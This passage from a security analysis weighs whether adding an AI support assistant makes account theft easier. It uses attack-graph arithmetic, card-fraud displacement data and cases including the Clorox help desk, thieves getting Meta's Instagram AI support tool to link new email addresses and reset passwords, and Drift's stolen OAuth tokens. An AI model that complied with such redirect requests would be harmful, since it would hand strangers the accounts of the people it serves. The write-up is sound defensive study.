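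| Defences | Controlling the messages | Injecting the instruction | Whole route | Overall score | Cost level (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Tie sessions to trusted devices | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Harden all five ways to control the messages | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Clean the input and separate it from instructions | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
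| Harden all five ways and have a person approve high-impact actions | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

Securing users' devices helps only a little because the attacker can use a stolen login instead. Hardening all five ways works better. Human approval then adds cost without improving the score. Nagaraja and Bahsi say one advantage of their method is that it warns against paying twice for the same protection.

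That warning follows from the rule that only the hardest step counts. Suppose two controls in series each independently stop nine attackers in ten. One attacker in 100 gets past both, but the rule gives the pair the same score as either control alone. The method thus undervalues a second barrier, but Nagaraja and Bahsi still recommend human approval as a last resort for dangerous actions.

Another of the method's rules can make an extra route look like an improvement. If at least half the ways of controlling the messages are complicated, the method treats the injection as complicated too. Initially, four of the five ways are simple. If the hospital opened three more ways in, all complicated, half of the eight would be complicated, and the score of the whole route would fall from 3.89 to 2.22. The system could not have become safer, because the attacker would still have every old way in. An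 analysis of what an added channel does should therefore leave this rule out.

The trees are more useful for finding choke points, the weaknesses that several routes share. Prompt injection appears under all three goals, so a control against it protects against all three. All seven ways of blocking access to records depend on the same group of five weaknesses, any one of which is enough. Two of these, poor authentication and plug-in interfaces that accept unlimited input, each score 3.89, so repairing only one leaves the score unchanged, while repairing both lowers it to 2.84.

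Anyone can open the shop's chat, whereas the hospital's users have accounts. A malicious user of the shop's chat therefore needs no privileges, so this way of controlling the messages scores 3.89 instead of 2.84. Hardening the other four ways would not help the shop. Its choke point is further in, where the model's request reaches the account.

### Spreading a fixed budget over more routes

*Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs* (Abdallah, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2020) calculates how a defender should divide a budget among the steps of an attack graph. In the simplest version, an attacker gets through a step with probability e^(−x), where x is the amount the defender spends on it. The attacker always gets through an undefended step, and each extra unit of spending on a step cuts the chance of getting through it by about 63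 percent. The attacker knows the defences and takes the route most likely to succeed.

The chance of completing a route is the product of the chances at its steps:

e^(−x₁) × e^(−x₂) × … × e^(−xₖ) = e^(−(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₖ))

The attacker's chance of success on a route depends only on the total spending along it. Suppose the defender has a budget B and the graph has at most N routes with no step in common. Money spent on one of these routes does not protect the others, so at least one of them gets B/N or less. The attacker's best chance is therefore at least e^(−B/N).

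The defender can achieve exactly that figure. By Menger's theorem in graph theory, the minimum cut in such a graph consists of N steps, and the defender spends B/N on each of them. Every route to the asset passes through at least one of these steps, so every route has at least B/N spent on it.

If the defender has a budget of 4 units, the attacker's best chance of success is 1.8 percent with one route, 13.5 percent with two and 26.4 percent with three. To keep the chance at 1.8 percent, the defender needs another 4 units for each additional separate route. An AI channel can therefore weaken a system even if the channel has no flaws specific to AI, because the same budget has to protect more routes.

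This applies only to separate routes. If all three channels pass through one shared check, the minimum cut is a single step. The defender can put all 4 units there, and the attacker's best chance is 1.8 percent again. The company can therefore add channels without spreading its defences more thinly, as long as none of them bypasses the check.

Abdallah and colleagues note that their result also holds if steps are hard to begin with, as long as every route starts out equally hard. The calculation changes if the new route starts out harder than the others. With a budget of 4 and two old routes that always succeed when undefended, adding a third that succeeds 30 percent of the time raises the attacker's best chance from 13.5 to 17.6 percent. If the third route succeeds only 10 percent of the time, the attacker's best chance stays at 13.5 percent, because the new route is less likely to succeed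 undefended than the old ones are when defended. A company can thus limit the dilution by giving the assistant few powers from the start.

People don't always put their defences where the calculation shows they work best. In *MORSHED*, Abdallah, Khalil and colleagues (2020) had 145 students distribute 24 units of defence over a network in which every route crossed one critical step. The students had ten rounds and a cash incentive to protect the target. The best choice was to put all 24 units on the critical step, but only 27 percent of the students did so. One explanation is that people overrate small probabilities and underrate large ones, so a little protection in many places looks better than it is. In a graph where the routes share their first and last steps but split in between, an attacker facing a defender with a budget of 4 and a marked bias of this kind (α = 0.5 in the model) has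 a 3.6 percent chance of success, compared with 1.8 percent against an unbiased defender. The participants were students rather than security managers, but the paper cites a review in which 9 of 13 direct comparisons found no difference between students and professionals. A manager who adds a chat assistant may likewise give every channel a little extra protection when all of it should go to the check they share.

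### A worked example of account recovery

The shop can use the same arithmetic to compare ways of deploying its chat assistant. The probabilities below are invented, and each is the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

- **Login page.** The thief has the customer's password with probability 0.10 and gets hold of the one-time code with probability 0.05. The route succeeds with probability 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005.
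- **Human help desk.** The thief persuades a clerk to change the email address with probability 0.04 and answers the identity questions with probability 0.5, which gives 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02.
- **Chat assistant.** The thief persuades the model with probability 0.30 and answers the same questions with probability 0.5, which gives 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15.

Before the shop adds the chat, the thief's best route is the help desk, with a 0.02 chance of success. Adding the chat raises the thief's best chance to 0.15, 7.5 times as high.

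The shop can replace the identity questions with a check outside the model, a one-time code sent to the customer's phone. The thief gets past this check with probability 0.05, as on the login page, so the chat route falls to 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015. The shop can also put the same check on the help desk, which lowers that route to 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.002. Its options are then as follows:

| Deployment | Login page | Help desk | Chat | Thief's best chance |
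|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chat, questions at the desk | 0.005 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| Chat added, questions at both | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Chat added with the code check, questions at the desk | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.02 |
| Chat with the code check, desk closed | 0.005 | – | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Chat and desk both with the code check | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| No chat, desk with the code check | 0.005 | 0.002 | – | 0.005 |

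If the shop adds the chat with the code check and leaves the desk unchanged, the thief keeps phoning the desk, and the best chance of stealing an account stays at 0.02. If the shop also closes the desk, that chance falls to 0.015. A manager could then fairly report that replacing the clerks with an AI assistant cut the thief's best chance by a quarter.

But the shop could have put the code check on the desk and never opened the chat, which would have lowered the thief's best chance to 0.005. Compared with that option, the replacement triples the risk. The code check lowered the risk, and the chat assistant raised it part of the way back. So whether an AI channel has made a system safer depends on what the company would otherwise have done with the same controls. A fair test of the channel itself gives the old channels the same check.

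### What repeated attempts change

Abdallah and colleagues assume that the company detects and removes the attacker after one failed step. That may suit a phone line where a suspicious clerk flags the account. A thief in a chat can often close the window and begin again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

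1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a thief can make five phone calls before the clerks become suspicious, but can run 100 chats from a script. At the table's 0.02 chance of success per call, five calls give the thief a 10 percent chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.015 per chat, 100 chats give a 78 percent chance. Each chat is slightly less likely to succeed than a call, but the thief needs only seven chats to have a better chance than with five calls.

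The shop could limit the number of attempts. With five chats, the thief's chance is 7.3 percent, which is lower than with the phone calls. Without a limit, the shop would have to reduce the chance per chat to about 0.1 percent, a fifteenth of its value in the example, to bring 100 chats down to the level of five calls. The limit also has to cover attempts from many devices and against many accounts, since a thief who would accept any customer's account can try each one once.

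The 78 percent figure assumes that the attempts are independent, which they may not be for a single account. Suppose the thief can get the one-time code only by hijacking the customer's phone number, which works for 5 percent of customers. If the thief controls the number, each chat has a 30 percent chance of success and at least one of 100 chats will almost certainly succeed, but otherwise all 100 fail. The chance of getting into that account is therefore about 5 percent, and more chats would not raise it above that. If each of the 100 chats concerns a different customer, the attempts are independent, and the chance of getting into at least one account is 78 percent.

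A check outside the model therefore protects an individual customer against repeated attempts if the thief's success depends on something that trying again cannot change. An instruction to the model protects the customer less, because the thief can reword the request.

### How far the calculations can be trusted

Published graphs often use probabilities that are hardly better supported than those in the shop example. *Host Attack Graph for Botnet Propagation* (2026) divides a flaw's severity score by ten, so a score of 8.8 becomes an 88 percent chance of success. But a severity score also reflects how much harm a flaw can do, so it does not measure how often an attack works. *Stochastic Simulation Techniques for Inference and Sensitivity Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2021) notes that analysts often estimate the probabilities from prior knowledge, and provides a way to calculate how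 much the result changes when an estimate changes.

The shop can do this by hand. The least certain number is the 0.30 chance of persuading the model, since measured attack success rates vary widely. If the true figure is above 0.40, replacing the desk with the chat makes accounts easier to steal than they are today. If it is 0.10 or less, the replacement is as safe as a desk with the code check. The strength of the code check matters less to that comparison, because the same code also protects the login page. However strong the check is, the thief's chance of success is three times as high with the replacement as with the desk and code check.

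The graphs also leave things out. *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2015) makes assumptions that it describes as similar to those of other work. It assumes that exploiting a flaw on one machine does not change the chance of exploiting the same flaw on another, that attackers do not improve during an attack, and that all attackers have the same skills. The model excludes unknown flaws, insiders and social engineering. These omissions are serious for the shop because two of the three routes depend mainly on talking somebody into a change. The successes are not independent either, since a trick that fools the assistant once may work for the next customer too.

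Evidence on attacks that pass through several AI agents is uneven, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of such attacks, describes it as sparse for one recurring path. The survey recommends that evaluators confirm the final consequence before they assign a risk to the whole system. At the shop, if the assistant agrees to change an email address during a test, that establishes one step of the route. The tester still has to check whether the address changed in the database.

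Attack graphs have rarely been tested against real attackers. Sommestad and Sandström (2015), in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, ran MulVAL on the networks of eight fictitious organisations with 199 machines. Two teams of Swedish security specialists then attacked the networks for two days with publicly available tools. They took full control of 6 of the 80 machines (8 percent) where MulVAL had predicted that this was possible, and 34 of the 119 (29 percent) where it had predicted that it was impossible.

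The 74 machines that MulVAL listed as possible targets but nobody took over are weak evidence against it, since the attackers had only two days and did not try every route. The 34 machines that were taken over despite being listed as impossible are plain errors. The vulnerability scanner had missed the flaws that the attackers used on all 34. When Sommestad and Sandström added those flaws by hand, MulVAL got only 7 more machines right, because its rules gave a network attacker limited privileges, when these attacks gave full control. After both corrections, it predicted all 40 takeovers. The networks were more vulnerable than a normal company's, but the test suggests that MulVAL's logic was sound and its input was poor. A route in a graph is therefore worth checking, but the absence of a route is weak evidence that none exists.

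Good information is even harder to get for an AI channel. A scanner can often recognise a vulnerable program from its version number, but nobody has a complete list of the sentences that will persuade a particular model. A shop can reliably establish facts only about the ordinary software around the model, such as which tools the assistant can call, whose accounts those tools can change and whether a separate program checks the request.

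## What attackers did when earlier channels were added or strengthened

An attack graph can list the routes into an account, and the models assume that attackers take the easiest one and switch when a defender blocks it. Payment cards provide a long test of that assumption. Between 2003 and 2006, British banks strengthened one route, paying in a shop, and left others almost unchanged. The industry published its losses by type of fraud before and after the change.

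### What the PIN blocked

Before chip and PIN, a shopper paid by signing a slip, and shop staff rarely checked the signature. *Chip & PIN 5 years on* (Murdoch, 2010) separates two changes that people often treat as one. The chip showed the terminal that the card was genuine, while the PIN showed that the person holding it was the customer, a check that cash machines already made. Anyone who stole a card from a handbag or the post now needed the PIN to use it in a shop.

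The banks could not upgrade everything at once, so each card kept its old magnetic stripe for terminals without a working chip reader, many of them abroad. Thieves could still copy the stripe. Purchases over the internet, by phone or by mail order involved neither the chip nor the PIN.

The table shows annual losses on UK cards in millions of pounds. The figures by type come from Electronic Payments International for 2004 to 2008, PYMNTS's *Card fraud losses at lowest level since 2000* (2011) for 2010 and UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) for 2025. PYMNTS also gives the losses abroad for 2006 to 2010. Card identity theft means opening or taking over a card account in someone else's name.

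| Type of fraud | 2004 | 2006 | 2008 | 2010 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote purchase | 150.8 | 212.7 | 328.4 | 226.9 | 423.5 |
| Counterfeit card | 129.7 | 98.6 | 169.8 | 47.6 | 4.7 |
| Lost or stolen card | 114.4 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 44.4 | 109.8 |
| Card stolen in the post | 72.9 | 15.4 | 10.2 | 8.4 | 2.8 |
| Card identity theft | 36.9 | 31.9 | 47.4 | 38.1 | 54.0 |
| Total | 504.8 | 427.0 | 609.9 | 365.4 | 594.9 |
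| Part of the total lost abroad | – | 117.1 | 230.1 | 93.9 | 149.8 |

Losses fell where shops and cash machines checked the chip and PIN. Between 2004 and 2008, they fell by 53 percent on lost and stolen cards and by 86 percent on cards stolen in the post. Losses at UK retailers fell by 67 percent between 2004 and 2009, according to Electronic Payments International. Pinsent Masons' *Card fraud in 2004 cost 504 million in UK* reports that thieves took £74.6 million from UK cash machines in 2004. In 2010 they took £33.2 million. Yet total card losses were 21 percent higher in 2008 than in 2004.

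Part of the increase came from abroad, where losses nearly doubled between 2006 and 2008. Criminals copied cards' magnetic stripes and PINs in Britain, then used the cloned cards in countries whose machines did not check the chip. The figures for fraud abroad combine purchases and withdrawals, so they do not show how much criminals withdrew from foreign cash machines.

Murdoch argues that the new system made this crime easier in some ways. Customers who had typed their PINs only into cash machines now also typed them into shop terminals, which are harder to secure. A criminal who tampered with a terminal could collect both the card details and the PIN, then use them to withdraw cash as well as buy goods. Böhme and Moore add that the banks correctly predicted the fall in losses on lost and stolen cards inside the UK, but did not foresee how quickly fraudsters would change tactics.

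The online shop could make a similar mistake if it used the same one-time code in every channel. Customers who type their code into the login page, read it to clerks and enter it in a chat window have more chances to give it to an impostor. A shared check still stops attackers from switching to a channel with a weaker one, but the shop then depends on the code staying secret in every channel.

### How much of the remote fraud had moved

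Losses on remote purchases more than doubled between 2004 and 2008. The industry first explained this as displacement, in which criminals who can no longer use one method turn to another. Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN sends card fraud online in the UK* (2005) reports that these losses rose by 29 percent between the first half of 2004 and the first half of 2005. APACS, the payments association, attributed that rise to the PIN's success in forcing fraudsters online.

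The timing fits that explanation, but remote fraud was already growing fast before shops introduced PINs. Levi and Handley (2002) found that it had reached 142 times its 1991 level, though from a very low base. The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact* reports that remote-purchase losses rose by 243 percent between 2001 and 2008, while the value of online shopping rose by 524 percent.

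Losses from remote purchase fraud rose 243 percent to £328.4 million in 2008, which implies losses of about £96 million in 2001. They grew by about 16 percent a year until 2004. At that rate, they would have reached about £277 million in 2008, £52 million less than the actual figure. Between 2004 and 2008, annual losses on stolen and intercepted cards fell by £123 million. By this rough estimate, fraud that moved to remote purchases replaced less than half of that fall.

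A different baseline, the growth of online shopping, shows no sign of displacement. If remote fraud had grown in proportion to it, losses would have reached almost £600 million, far more than they did. The baselines give different results because nobody knows how much remote fraud there would have been without the PIN. Murdoch makes the same point about the whole programme, which cost between £1 billion and £2 billion, noting that fraud rose but might have risen much more without it.

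The growth in fraud abroad is better evidence that criminals switched, because they needed the same kind of stolen data as before and used it where the chip check was missing. Remote fraud could have grown even if no criminal left another channel to commit it, since a growing channel can attract fraud of its own.

### What happened when the overseas route narrowed

Counterfeit fraud began a lasting fall only in 2009. Light Blue Touchpaper's *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012* reports that the industry attributed the fall to the spread of chip terminals abroad, which left fewer places to use a cloned magnetic stripe. Between 2008 and 2010, counterfeit losses fell by 72 percent and losses abroad by 59 percent.

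Remote-purchase losses fell by 31 percent over the same two years, and online banking losses fell from £52.5 million to £46.7 million. If criminals had simply moved to these routes, the losses should have risen. Banks were strengthening several routes at once. They were using more fraud-detection software, and more cardholders and retailers were signing up to schemes that asked online shoppers for a password. This fits Böhme and Moore's model, in which an attacker moves to the next route only if it is still profitable.

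But the published losses may exaggerate the improvement. Light Blue Touchpaper points out that they count losses to banks and merchants but not to customers whose banks refused a refund. Some banks introduced the online password with terms that made customers responsible for its use, so losses could shift to customers and drop out of the figures. Murdoch cites a consumer survey in which 20 percent of fraud victims did not get their money back.

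The fall in remote fraud did not last either, and losses rose to a peak of £506.4 million in 2018. Fraud through the overseas route never rose again in the same way, and counterfeit cards now account for less than 1 percent of card losses.

### Where the losses fall now

In 2025, remote purchases accounted for £423.5 million of the £594.9 million lost to fraud on UK cards, or 71 percent. Many online payments now require a one-time code. UK Finance says criminals trick customers into revealing the code, then use it to make a purchase or to add the card to a digital wallet on their own phone.

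The codes still seem to have made each theft less profitable. The average loss per case of remote-purchase fraud fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, and UK Finance partly credits the additional checks. But the number of cases rose from 1.4 million to 3.2 million over the same period. Thieves can make up for smaller thefts if they can reach more victims at low cost.

Criminals can avoid the bank's identity checks by persuading customers to send the money themselves, which the industry calls authorised push payment fraud. According to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), this fraud cost £316 million in the first half of 2026, 22 percent more than a year earlier. Losses from fraud without the account holder's permission, which includes card fraud, fell by 2 percent to £343.5 million. Authorised fraud made up 48 percent of all losses, compared with 35 percent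 in 2020.

Criminals seem to have adapted within this category too. In one type of scam, a customer tries to pay a real solicitor or builder, but a criminal substitutes another account number. Banks can catch some of these payments by checking whether the name matches the account. These scams made up more than half of authorised losses in 2020 and just under a quarter in 2025. But losses to fake sellers, investment schemes and romantic partners rose by 35 percent in 2025, to £437 million. A name check does little against these scams because the customer is paying the person they intended to pay. It is unclear from the figures whether the same criminals run both kinds of scam.

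An added channel can become the most common route for fraud while total losses fall, as happened with mobile banking. In 2025 it accounted for just over 25,000 of the 37,646 cases of fraud through online, telephone and mobile banking, and its cases rose by 21 percent in a year. But losses through the three channels together fell by 27 percent, to £104.4 million. UK Finance says that fraud in each channel follows how much customers use it, and that banks have kept improving the security of their apps. These figures are consistent with the minimum-cost argument, because losses also depend on how many people attack, how much they take and what else the banks change.

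### How much crime moves when one opportunity closes

Criminologists have studied displacement in many settings besides banking. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that made particular crimes harder to commit. They found displacement in 26 percent of the 574 observations. In 27 percent, crime also fell in places or among targets that the measure did not cover, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. Where crime did move to other places, usually less crime moved than was prevented.

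These results count against a simple version of the weakest-link model in which every attacker moves to the next route. They fit better if attackers have different skills and resources. A pickpocket who can no longer use stolen cards may not know how to set up a fake investment website, so the next route is easy for some thieves and out of reach for others. The model still describes how a determined attacker with many methods to choose from will get in, but it is less reliable for predicting how many crimes there will be.

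Suppose the shop suffers 100 thefts a year through its phone line and replaces the line with a chat assistant. If the attackers behind a quarter of those thefts switch to the chat and succeed as often as before, thefts fall to 25. This fall does not follow from the minimum-cost argument alone, which covers only the easiest route. But the chat may also attract people who would never have phoned. If they commit another 80 thefts, the total is 105, more than the original 100 even though most of the original thefts have stopped.

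Displacement studies mainly measure what happens when someone removes an opportunity for crime, so they provide little evidence about attackers drawn in by a new one. Their results may also not apply well to online attacks, because a burglar has to travel to another neighbourhood and learn its streets, whereas a fraudster can try a company's phone line, website and chat from one place. A company therefore needs to record attempts on an added AI channel before it can tell how many attackers moved there and how many were new.

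### Human support desks as the baseline

A company that replaces its support desk with an AI assistant needs to know how well the desk resisted attackers. Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, alleges in a lawsuit that its service desk was very weak. According to Today's General Counsel's *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification*, the outsourcing company Cognizant ran the desk from 2013 to 2023. Cognizant's staff could reset Clorox employees' passwords and second authentication factors. Clorox says they had to confirm a caller's identity through Clorox's verification system before a reset and notify the relevant people afterwards.

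Clorox alleges that in August 2023 a criminal phoned the desk, posed as an employee and got past these checks twice in one day. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) describes three partial transcripts in the complaint, which allegedly show staff resetting passwords without asking for an employee number or a manager's name. In one, the caller says they have no password and cannot connect, and the agent offers to provide one. Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025) quotes the complaint's claim that there were "no authentication questions asked".

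On this account, a phone call was enough to get round both the password and the second factor.

Cognizant denies responsibility. Its spokesman told CRN, in *Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication*, that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it reasonably performed, and that Clorox's own security was inept. Atkins (2026), in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*, reports that in March 2026 a California judge dismissed Clorox's claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the $380 million suit continue. The ruling does not decide whether the staff broke the rules or which company should pay. The dispute shows that the people guarding an account can work for a different company from the one that suffers the theft, which is the arrangement Anderson and Moore warn about.

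In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas support agents to copy customers' personal data. Coinbase said that the agents did not hand over passwords, and that the criminals wanted the data to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into sending them cryptocurrency. Replacing those agents with a language model would remove one way of getting the data, because criminals can't bribe a model. The company would still have to trust the employees and contractors who maintain the assistant or can read its conversations.

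Neither case shows how often support staff fail. If the Clorox caller had made only three calls and all three had worked, the true success rate would probably have been at least 37 percent, since a lower rate would produce three successes in a row less than about 5 percent of the time. But Clorox chose the transcripts to support its case, and the same criminals may have phoned many other desks without success. To measure the failure rate, a company would have to have testers try a fixed set of stories on its help desk and count the refusals as well as the resets. The 2 percent chance of success at the shop's help desk in the earlier example is therefore still invented, and the rate at a real desk could be much higher or lower.

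If an AI assistant had answered the Clorox calls with the identity rule written only in its instructions, it might have applied the rule to every caller, including those a hurried clerk would let through unchecked. It might also have failed to apply the rule to a caller who had practised on it for a week. Reset software that refused to act until the verification system had confirmed the caller would have prevented both the assistant and the clerk from handing over a password, however persuasive the caller was.

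Playing the recorded calls to an assistant would not settle the question either. The caller allegedly got in by asking plainly, so had no reason to try anything cleverer. If an assistant had refused, the caller would have reworded the request and tried again. A fair comparison would give the same attackers the same goal and enough time to adapt to both the help desk and the assistant.

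## Recorded attacks through AI channels

Recorded attacks can show which control failed, but they can't provide a fair comparison between a system's help desk and its AI assistant, because attackers don't spend equal time on each. Two attacks are documented well enough to reconstruct. In the spring of 2026, thieves took over Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support tool, and Meta had to explain the flaw to American state officials. In August 2025, thieves stole access keys held by Drift, an AI chat product, and used them to copy records from companies that had installed it, without having to deceive or even interact with Drift's language model.

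### Instagram, April to May 2026

Meta introduced its assistant when users had little access to human support. The *Class Action Complaint* (2024), filed by users against Meta, alleges that the company cut its customer support team in mass layoffs in late 2022 and early 2023, and that hacked users could no longer get their accounts back. It cites a letter from state attorneys general, according to which complaints about account takeovers had risen by 270 to 740 percent in a year. These are one side's allegations, and the suit predates the AI tool. But Krebs on Security quotes a security blog that describes Instagram's support similarly, saying that recovering an account could take weeks of messages to an automated ticket system.

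An assistant that answers at once helps people who are locked out of their accounts, but it also helps thieves. A support desk that hardly responds is difficult to exploit, and a company loses that accidental protection when it replaces the desk with a responsive one.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, describes the tool, which Meta calls High Touch Support. Users who cannot log in can ask it to email them a password-reset link. The system should have refused if the address a person gave differed from the one on the account. Because of a bug, it did not properly compare the two, and it sent links to addresses that had no connection with the account.

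Krebs on Security describes the thieves' video, in which a thief connects through a server near the account owner's home town, asks for a password reset and opens a chat with the assistant. The thief asks the assistant to link a new email address to the account. The assistant sends a code to that address, the thief enters the code in the chat, and a button for resetting the password appears. Although the exchange resembled an identity check, the code proved only that the thief had access to the new email address.

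The thieves bypassed three controls. They avoided Instagram's automatic checks for unusual locations by appearing to be in the expected place. They did not need the old password because the tool let them set a new one. They also did not need the owner's mailbox, which normally protects a password reset, because the system accepted theirs instead. The shop's attack graph contained the same sequence.

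Meta said in a March announcement that its AI system could prevent an account takeover by noticing a new location, a changed password and profile edits in combination (quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Meta AI product marketed as boosting support and safety*, 2026). The thieves disguised their location and changed the password through Meta's own support tool, which may have made the change look legitimate.

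### Why a second factor stopped the takeover

A thief who had used the assistant to reset the password could log in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. The reset left the second factor in place, and the thief could not complete that step. On an account without two-factor authentication, getting in now took only a few minutes of chat.

The thieves reported the same limit, saying their method failed against every account with a second factor. Krebs on Security notes that even a code sent by text message, the weakest kind that Instagram offers, would probably have been enough to stop them. Tangermann (2026) wrote in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* on 1 June that changing the email address allowed hackers to complete two-factor authentication, which contradicts both Meta and the thieves. Tangermann may have mistaken the code sent to the thief's new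 address for a second factor.

The assistant could not switch off the second factor, which protected these Instagram accounts. If it had been able to do so for users who had lost their phones, the thieves could have asked for that too. Clorox's help desk, by contrast, allegedly reset both factors for a caller. A company that wants its assistant to help every locked-out customer will be under pressure to let it switch off the second factor.

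### What the figure of 20,225 counts

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected worldwide, 30 of them in Maine. It dates the breach to 17 April and Meta's discovery of it to 31 May. Meta counted users who had no second factor, whose password had been reset through the support tool, and whose account an unauthorised person had probably accessed.

Meta calls the figure an upper bound because some of these people may have been the real owners. A user who has lost access to an old mailbox and gives a new address leaves much the same trace as a thief. But the figure is an upper bound only on takeovers. It excludes failed requests and accounts where a thief reset the password but didn't pass the second factor. It therefore doesn't give the attack success rate, which would require the number of attempts, or the rate at which the tool sent links to the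 wrong person, which would require the number of legitimate users it helped.

The 20,225 takeovers average about 450 a day over the period, though they probably were not evenly spread. Krebs on Security reports that instructions were circulating widely on the messaging service Telegram on 31 May, while Tangermann reports that the news site 404 Media had seen Telegram messages suggesting that people had known of the flaw for months. Meta launched the assistant in March, so some thieves may have used the flaw before 17 April, or may have known of it for less time than they claimed.

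Short Instagram names already sold as collectibles, and according to Krebs on Security, the thieves claimed that the names they took were worth more than half a million dollars. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026) lists what such a theft used to require: tricking the owner with a fake message, breaking into the owner's email, or bribing someone at a phone company to transfer the owner's number. These methods took time or money for each victim. The chatbot required very little of either, so it became the weakest link for accounts without a second factor and made ordinary accounts worth stealing along with the valuable ones.

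### The repair

Meta says it disabled the tool on the day it identified the attack and cancelled every outstanding reset link that the faulty code had generated. It then locked all potentially affected accounts until their owners proved their identity, and told the owners to choose new passwords. Meta promised not to relaunch the tool until it had added a step that properly compares email addresses before any reset begins. It also began reviewing similar recovery processes in its other products.

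It is unclear when the method stopped working. The Next Web reports that a Meta spokesman declared the problem fixed on Monday 1 June, but that more users reported losing their accounts on Tuesday. It also reports that members of the Telegram channels said the method still worked, though people who sell stolen names have a reason to say so. Either Meta did not switch off the tool completely on 31 May, or the Tuesday victims had lost their accounts earlier and noticed late, or they lost them by another method.

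The planned repair is a check in ordinary software, so a thief cannot defeat it by rewording the request. It is also easy to add, because Instagram already stores the address the software has to compare. But it closes the route permanently only if no other recovery process has the same gap, and Meta's review has to determine whether any does.

### The chatbot or the code

Meta and its critics disagree about what failed. In its letter, Meta says that the support tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blames a bug in "a separate code path". In *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, Schneier (2026) argues that Meta had probably blocked this trick, but that many others exist and nobody can block them as a class. He concludes that chatbots built on language models "are not trustworthy enough for this application". Neither statement answers the other directly. Schneier published on 4 June,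 the day before Meta's letter, and relied on press reports and the thieves' video. Meta has seen the code, but has a commercial interest in clearing the AI.

Instagram's software sent reset links without comparing the email address it was given with the one on file, and that was enough to cause this failure, however gullible the assistant was. If the same software had been behind an ordinary web form, with no language model involved, anyone could have taken over any account that lacked a second factor by entering the account name and their own email address. If the software had compared the addresses, it would have refused to send a link to a thief's address, even when a completely gullible assistant requested it.

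Meta's account of the immediate cause is convincing. Ian Goldin, a researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, compares AI bots to human support staff who are eager to help and can be tricked, but in the reported conversation the thieves made a plain request.

The claim that the tool worked as intended is harder to accept in full. In the video, the assistant agrees to add a new email address to the account, which goes beyond sending a link to an existing one. People who have lost their old mailbox need that service, but checking the new address against the one on file cannot verify them, because the two will always differ. Something else has to establish who they are. If Meta left that judgement to the model, Schneier's objection applies. If Meta never intended the assistant to accept new addresses, the fix will block these users. The letter does not describe the model's instructions.

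The form in the thought experiment also differs from the one Instagram had. Instagram's ordinary reset page presumably sent links only to registered addresses, since thieves would otherwise have used that page instead of the chat. Meta had a working control on one channel and opened another without it. MITRE's catalogue calls this weakness an unprotected alternate channel, and a new phone app or partner website could also have introduced it. Adding a channel caused the takeovers, and the AI tool mattered because it gave Meta a reason to build a new way into account recovery.

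The Next Web goes further and says that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity. That is an assumption, and the transcripts in the Clorox lawsuit are evidence against it. A clerk using the same faulty software could also have sent a link to a stranger's address. But the clerk might have become suspicious when the same person called about a tenth account. Even if every clerk had been careless, the company might have had too few of them to process 450 thefts a day, which would have limited the damage.

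Schneier's wider point still holds for decisions that software can't settle with a simple comparison. One reader replied to the post that the software should send reset emails only to addresses registered earlier, and that the AI should never handle the reset codes. With both rules in place, no message to the assistant could redirect a reset link. But Meta also advertised the assistant as a way to report impostor accounts. If it had the power to remove them, a thief might persuade it that the real owner was the impostor. Software could not check that claim by comparing two strings, so Meta would still be relying on the model's judgement, even if account recovery were safe.

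### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Many of these companies connected Drift to Salesforce, the service where they keep records of their customers, sales and support requests, so that Drift could pass on information from its chats.

They made the connection with OAuth, a standard way to let one program use an account in another without giving it the password. Suppose the online shop installs Drift. An employee signs in to Salesforce, with a second factor if the shop requires one, and approves Drift's access. Salesforce then gives Drift an access token, a long string of characters that stands for this permission, and Drift includes it with every request to Salesforce. Access tokens usually expire soon, so Drift may also receive a refresh token, which it can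 exchange for a new access token without asking the employee again.

This is safer than sharing a password because the shop can restrict what a token allows and can cancel it without changing anyone's login. But a token of this kind, like Hardy's capabilities, carries its own authority and works for whoever holds it, so the holder has to guard it. Salesforce checked the employee's identity when it issued the token and does not check again each time someone uses it. A thief with a copy therefore needs neither a password nor a second factor, and changing the employee's password may not stop the thief.

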